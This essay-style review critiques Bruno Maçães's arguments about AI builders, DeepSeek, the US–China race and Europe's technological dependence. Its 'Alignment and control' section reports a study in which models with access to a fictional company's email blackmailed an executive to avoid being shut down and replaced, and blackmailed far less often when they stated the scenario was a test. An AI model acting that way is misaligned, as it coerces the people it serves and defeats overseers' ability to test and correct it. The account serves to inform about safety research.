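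That was a reasonable account of a model trained only to continue text. Where most people would make a certain mistake, such a model predicts well by making it too. But developers now add reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In his 2025 essay, prompted by the Chinese company DeepSeek, Maçães writes that this technique creates opportunities for "genuine insight rather than rote memorisation". He does not say what this means for his claim that models write fiction.

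DeepSeek's own results are strong evidence against that claim. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company's researchers took a model trained on text and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. Its average score on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. Merely predicting what people would write, mistakes included, would not explain that improvement.

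Competition problems have answers that a program can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such problems. Nobody can check an answer about the rights of Palestinians this way, so on such questions a model still depends heavily on its corpus and its developer's preferences. Maçães's account now holds much better for politics than for mathematics. This may strengthen his warning about hidden policies, because people who have good reason to trust a model's mathematical answers may come to trust its political ones too.

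### Alignment and control

Both the chapter and the essay quote Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, in which people hand their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this "only permitted other men with machines to enslave them". Maçães fears the people who control machines. He foresees "a radical increase in the centrality of sovereign power", a phrase McAleer quotes in the review on Kritik Bakis. In the essay he imagines a global brain that directs all social and economic activity towards a secret aim. Its builder is in god mode, and the people inside cannot appeal to any outside authority.

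Many AI safety researchers worry instead about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Shelley reads *World Builders* as suggesting that this problem "will really just solve itself" once one of the builders has won. If this reading is right, Maçães conflates two problems. A victory might settle whose aims the dominant model should serve, but it would not make the model serve them.

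Shelley also thinks that Maçães plays down surveillance. Maçães expects AI and the metaverse to "form a single complex", which Shelley thinks would mean unsurpassed surveillance. Maçães replies that metadata, the records of what someone does online, targets a virtual avatar, so one could argue "the real person is left alone". His own story of the New York executive who lost her job over a tweet refutes this.

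Shelley's complaint that the builders go unnamed also matters for alignment. A company trains a foundation model, a government regulates the company, and other firms fine-tune the model. When these parties disagree, there is no single will for the model to carry out. Shelley is less fair when he describes the argument's tone as techno-enthusiasm and "ironic resignation". Maçães expresses plenty of alarm in the essay, summing up the relation between programmers and users as "Masters and slaves".

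Maçães writes nothing in the essay or the newsletter about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. He comes close in the essay when he observes that AI seems to have begun improving itself at the speed of computers, but he adds only "Buckle up." Shelley quotes a passage from the book that comes closer. It describes states operating inside a largely automated global system that "seems increasingly able to dictate outcomes", next to which even a brilliant statesman's scheming looks childish. If the system can dictate outcomes to statesmen, it may also dictate them to its builders, which would leave nobody in god mode.

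Maçães's own theory gives him reason to take this possibility seriously. In the chapter, he argues that a virtual world needs an order that comes from neither nature nor human will, because a world that ran on human will would not be autonomous. In his account, AI is meant to provide that order. But if a model's order does not come from human will, the model is poorly suited to imposing human will on others. Developers let training produce most of the model, and they also have trouble interpreting what is in it.

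In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models would act against the organisations that use them. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 control of the email system at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and replace it, and that he was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, as did Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79 percent. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced.

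There is no sign that any of the three developers wanted this, so the results do not fit Maçães's picture of a builder's will in disguise. People do have some control over the models, since explicit instructions against such behaviour made blackmail rarer, though they did not stop it. In a further test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in under 7 percent of those where it stated that it was being tested. This makes it harder to learn from tests how a model would behave in use. A country that runs its ministries on a foreign model has to worry about aims the builder never chose as well as aims the builder hid, and a builder that uses the same model at home is also exposed to the aims it never chose.

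## The American and Chinese AI race, and Europe's place in it

DeepSeek, a Chinese company with about 200 employees, was Maçães's main example of how one country's model might come to run other countries' institutions. On 27 January 2025, technology shares lost about a trillion dollars after investors noticed how little DeepSeek said it had spent training its models. *The race to God Mode* appeared nine days later.

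In the essay, Maçães argues that DeepSeek's low costs could give it power over how people think. DeepSeek trained a model for about $6 million and let anyone download it. Because the model is cheap and good, young entrepreneurs worldwide may build their products on it. While travelling in India the week after the launch, Maçães heard of people there downloading it and discussing applications in healthcare and finance. He expects the most important products to be agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as negotiating a deal or replacing a doctor at a routine appointment. An agent runs on a foundation model, and whoever trained that model has set the conditions in which the agent works. Once agents do much of a society's work, the model becomes "the infrastructure of thought", and its maker shapes how users see the world.

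Giving the model away is part of the strategy. Maçães argues that a builder has to find a place for everyone, or someone else will build a more general world on top of theirs, as later civilisations built their cities over earlier ones.

### What DeepSeek's own papers report

The $6 million figure is real but covers less than the essay implies. It comes from the technical report on DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), the general model from which the company made R1, its reasoning model. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which comes to $5.576 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek says this excludes earlier research and experiments. Training R1 on top of V3 cost about $294,000 more, according to the version of the R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025. Maçães compares the $6 million with the $100 billion that American companies might spend on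 data centres, but a data centre trains and runs many models over several years.

He also calls DeepSeek's 2,048 Nvidia chips "older and slower". They were H800s, which Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers after the export controls of October 2022. The H800 was from the same generation as the H100, which American laboratories were then using, and its main handicap was slower data exchange with other chips. Washington banned its sale to China a year later. DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slow connection very well, but they hadn't shown that China could do without advanced American chips.

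Maçães thought it plausible that Nvidia's earlier peak value of over $3.6 trillion was unsustainable, but by October 2025 the company was worth $5 trillion. He had allowed for this possibility, since he also wrote that better algorithms might make chips more useful.

Maçães confuses two DeepSeek models when he discusses reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero mainly by rewarding correct answers, and that model reasoned well but mixed languages and gave answers that were hard to read. For R1, the model that people in India were downloading, DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3 on thousands of worked examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, a quarter of them on subjects such as writing and factual questions, and finished with more reinforcement learning, partly to match human preferences. So R1 did not learn on its own, contrary to what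 Maçães suggests. This correction supports his larger argument, because every extra stage of training gives the developer another chance to influence what the model says about politics.

Maçães's claim that AI "has begun to improve itself" depends partly on distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. For DeepSeek's R1 paper, researchers trained one copy of a mid-sized model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba on R1's outputs and another with reinforcement learning alone. The first copy scored 72.6 percent on the AIME mathematics competition and the second 47 percent. The distilled copy came close to R1's own score of 79.8 percent but did not exceed it. The researchers concluded that going beyond the current limits might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

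If OpenAI was right, DeepSeek had found a cheap way to catch up, which is different from AI improving itself. Maçães's prediction has held up better than his evidence for it, since AI systems now do a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. But distillation makes god mode harder to keep, because when a company sells access to its model, rivals can use that access to copy some of what the model can do.

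### One world or several

Maçães has since become more confident about China. He told New Lines in February 2025 that technology's centre of gravity might shift there from the West, reversing "how the world has been for 500 or 600 years". He was more cautious at a talk in Delhi reported by ThePrint, saying nobody yet knew whether the United States or China would win. In May 2026 he told the Spanish outlet Agenda Pública that in 10 or 15 years the technology Europe needs may be Chinese. In the same interview, López Plana's *The generation in power in Europe is still living in 1989* (2026), he again argued that American chip controls speed up China's own chipmaking.

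In *Exit*, his 2025 manifesto, Maçães recommends a different policy. According to the summary by its publisher, the New Lines Institute, he contrasts Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary under Joe Biden, who wanted to slow Chinese innovation, with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who wants to sell everywhere and make his technology indispensable. Maçães prefers Huang's approach, on the principle that every country should be free to develop. But the approach also suits a country that wants god mode, because Chinese laboratories remain users of an American system as long as they train on Nvidia's chips, as DeepSeek did.

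China's strength is clearest in manufacturing. It makes 70 percent of the world's drones, electric vehicles, lithium-ion batteries and solar cells, and deploys more industrial robots than all other countries combined, according to New Yorker figures that Axios (2026) summarised. If factories come to run on AI models, as Maçães expects, China has the most factories to try them in. However, these figures are weak evidence of whose models the rest of the world will use.

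Developers outside China adopted Chinese models, much as Maçães predicted. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that models from Chinese developers accounted for about 17 percent of downloads over the previous year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, slightly more than models from American developers. A download may never lead to a product, so use is a better measure. OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many different models, reported in December 2025 that Chinese open-weight models had handled about 13 percent of its traffic over a year, and almost 30 percent in some weeks. Its customers tend to compare models and switch between them, and the share among large companies was probably lower.

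The best models are still American. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. As of December 2026, the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and remain some months behind that frontier. A cheap model seven months behind is good enough for many products, so Chinese models can spread despite the gap.

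American companies also have far more direct users than Chinese companies in most of the world. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said a month later that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Many people use both. Neither company offers its chatbot in mainland China. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 89 percent of the market in China, 56 percent in Belarus and 43 percent in Russia, and that its use was two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions.

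In lines that Shelley quotes, Maçães writes that people could one day live in "a Chinese or American world" and wants readers to take this "as literally as possible". Graham McAleer, in a review first published by Law & Liberty in April 2025 and reposted by Kritik Bakis, takes him to mean that everyone will end up in the same artificial cosmos, built by one superpower or the other. Nothing like this has happened by late 2026. Someone in Nairobi may use ChatGPT and a local company's app that runs on a Chinese model on the same day. *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) argues that the United States and China are following different paths to leadership in AI.

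Some products use both American and Chinese models. Manus, an AI agent from a start-up with Chinese founders, ran on Anthropic's Claude and modified versions of Alibaba's models when it came out in March 2025. In the essay, the foundation model is "the virtual world within which these agents operate". Manus operated in two such worlds, and its developers could replace either model.

DeepSeek's openness poses a more serious difficulty. It helped the company's models spread, but it also took away the company's power to change the rules later, which world building requires. Once someone has downloaded R1, DeepSeek cannot update that copy, switch it off or see how people use it. Others can change it, as the American search company Perplexity did in February 2025, when it released a version retrained to answer questions Beijing censors. DeepSeek still influences users through any political slant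 it trained into the model that nobody has removed, and developers who want a better model may wait for its next release. But this influence is much weaker than god mode. OpenAI and Google can alter their chatbots overnight for over a billion people, so the closed American models fit Maçães's theory better than the Chinese model he wrote the essay about.

Maçães sees "some democratic possibilities" in open release, and he writes that newcomers can enter the race to build a foundation model. He thinks the democratic implications end once a model becomes dominant. They would last longer if no model became dominant, and so far competition has kept users and developers moving between several models.

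### Who controls the models, states or companies?

Maçães told New Lines that "the most powerful states" would be those producing and shaping AI models. So far, private companies have produced nearly all of the important ones, and some have encouraged Washington to see their business as a national contest. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought it the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. His company stood to gain if the government agreed. The advertisement shows companies helping to shape how the government thinks about the rivalry, though it doesn't show that the rivalry is imaginary.

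Elsewhere Maçães takes the power of these companies seriously. In *Bruno's Newsletter #3* he describes an industry that grew up outside politics and discovered it late, with an effect like "alcohol on an empty stomach". He thinks its leaders approach societies as engineers and look for natural facts where they should look for justice. In the May 2026 interview he went further and compared the rise of technology oligarchs to Russia after the Soviet collapse, when people exercised power directly because institutions had stopped working. He said the state "can no longer react", a claim that is hard to reconcile with *World Builders*, in which AI greatly increases sovereign power.

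The dispute between the American government and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, is a good test of both views. It began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage American systems. *AI and Its Discontents* (Dispatches, 2026) dates the designation to 27 February 2026.

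On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This is close to Maçães's reasoning in his 2025 essay, written before the ruling, that a model's maker keeps some power over whoever uses it, even the strongest military in the world. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

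The designation allowed the Pentagon to shut Anthropic out, but not to control Claude. In the terms of *World Builders*, the government was a user of a world that a company had built, and it chose to leave that world.

Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its most advanced models, according to Fortune's *Europe's tech sovereignty is facing its biggest test yet* (2026). The interruption was brief, but it resembles the Huawei case, in which Washington also decided who could buy from American suppliers. A government can control who uses a model without having any say over what it tells them.

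Beijing has more of both kinds of control. Its regulations already set the values that developers' public services must uphold. According to The Portugal Post (2026), Beijing also vetoed Meta's €1.7 billion purchase of Manus in 2026, even though the start-up had moved to Singapore. Maçães's picture of the state as programmer therefore suits China better than the United States, where the government and the companies share power and have fought over it in court. A source with a senior role in bringing AI into government described a similar "war" between engineers, owners and politicians to the New Statesman (2026).

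### Europe's dependence

For Europeans, it made little practical difference whether Anthropic or Washington had decided to cut them off. Arthur Mensch, head of Mistral, the leading European AI company, had warned that without its own infrastructure Europe could become a "vassal state" of American technology. Fortune reports that the subject quickly became a higher priority for European policymakers after the order.

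Maçães mostly blames Europe's weakness on the outlook of the people who govern it. He told López Plana that they were born between about 1955 and 1965 and formed their worldview when the Berlin Wall fell. In his view, they still see American power as entirely benign and want to win another Cold War, this time against China. He adds that the big think tanks in Europe are American and often serve American interests, so politicians seldom hear a serious case for autonomy. He thinks Europe's trouble is that its democracies have become less democratic and punish people who propose something different. He rejects the argument that democracies are too slow to compete with autocracies, because he thinks China moves slowly too.

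Maçães's own example of a country with the right outlook is Spain, which he praises for moving early on solar energy and seeking a realistic relationship with China. But Spain has no AI company near the frontier, so the right outlook is clearly not enough. *The EU's AI strategy*, from the Greek think tank ELIAMEP, gives a more concrete explanation, that European AI companies face barriers between national markets and cannot raise enough venture capital. A Spanish start-up has both problems whatever its government's outlook. Maçães could reply that a more ambitious generation would have removed the barriers long ago. He may be right, but he would need to show that fear of change has kept them in place, rather than, for example, national governments protecting their own firms.

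Maçães advises European states to stop waiting for Brussels. He says European positions form when individual states push for them, and that Portugal was wrong to wait for a common position, including when he was in its government. He wants Europe to treat energy as a single system and build its own think tanks. He also wants it to bring in Chinese factories along with Chinese products, on terms that create jobs and transfer technology, as China once did with Western companies. These proposals concern industry in general, and he does not discuss AI in the interview.

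EU leaders have started with computing power. At their first in-depth discussion of AI, in Dublin on 13 November 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that Europe planned to spend about €30 billion on seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres. Xinhua, the Chinese news agency, reported her as saying that technological sovereignty as a whole would cost €500 billion or more. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $300 billion of AI-related investment in 2025 alone, roughly ten times the cost of the seven centres.

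Maçães has not made this comparison with his theory himself, but the theory suggests that whether Europe controls its computing centres is a harder question than whether it spends enough. A centre gives Europe control only if Europeans also decide what runs on it and can keep it supplied. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand report in *La Machine #86* that Mistral has signed a multibillion-dollar deal to supply Microsoft with computing power from its European centres, which use thousands of Nvidia's latest chips. So the most promising European builder is renting capacity to one American company on hardware from another. The deal will bring in money that Mistral needs, and the centres are subject to European law, but Washington has already shown with Huawei that it can stop the supply of chips.

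Europe has leverage through ASML, whose machines Nvidia's manufacturers depend on. So far, Europe has used that leverage mainly to help Washington restrict China. Threatening to withhold the machines from factories that supply American companies would be extremely risky, because Europe relies on the United States for defence and, increasingly, for gas.

ELIAMEP recommends that Europe concentrate on leading in open-source AI to encourage businesses to adopt it. This is cheaper than trying to match the American companies, and European developers could begin with existing Chinese models. Maçães's enthusiasm for Chinese technology supports this approach, but his warning that no model is neutral is an argument against it. A hospital that downloads a Chinese model can keep using it whatever Beijing or Washington decides, which customers of Anthropic's best models could not do in 2026. The hospital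 would still have to check the model for political slant or a backdoor, and Europe would need people with the skills to do this.
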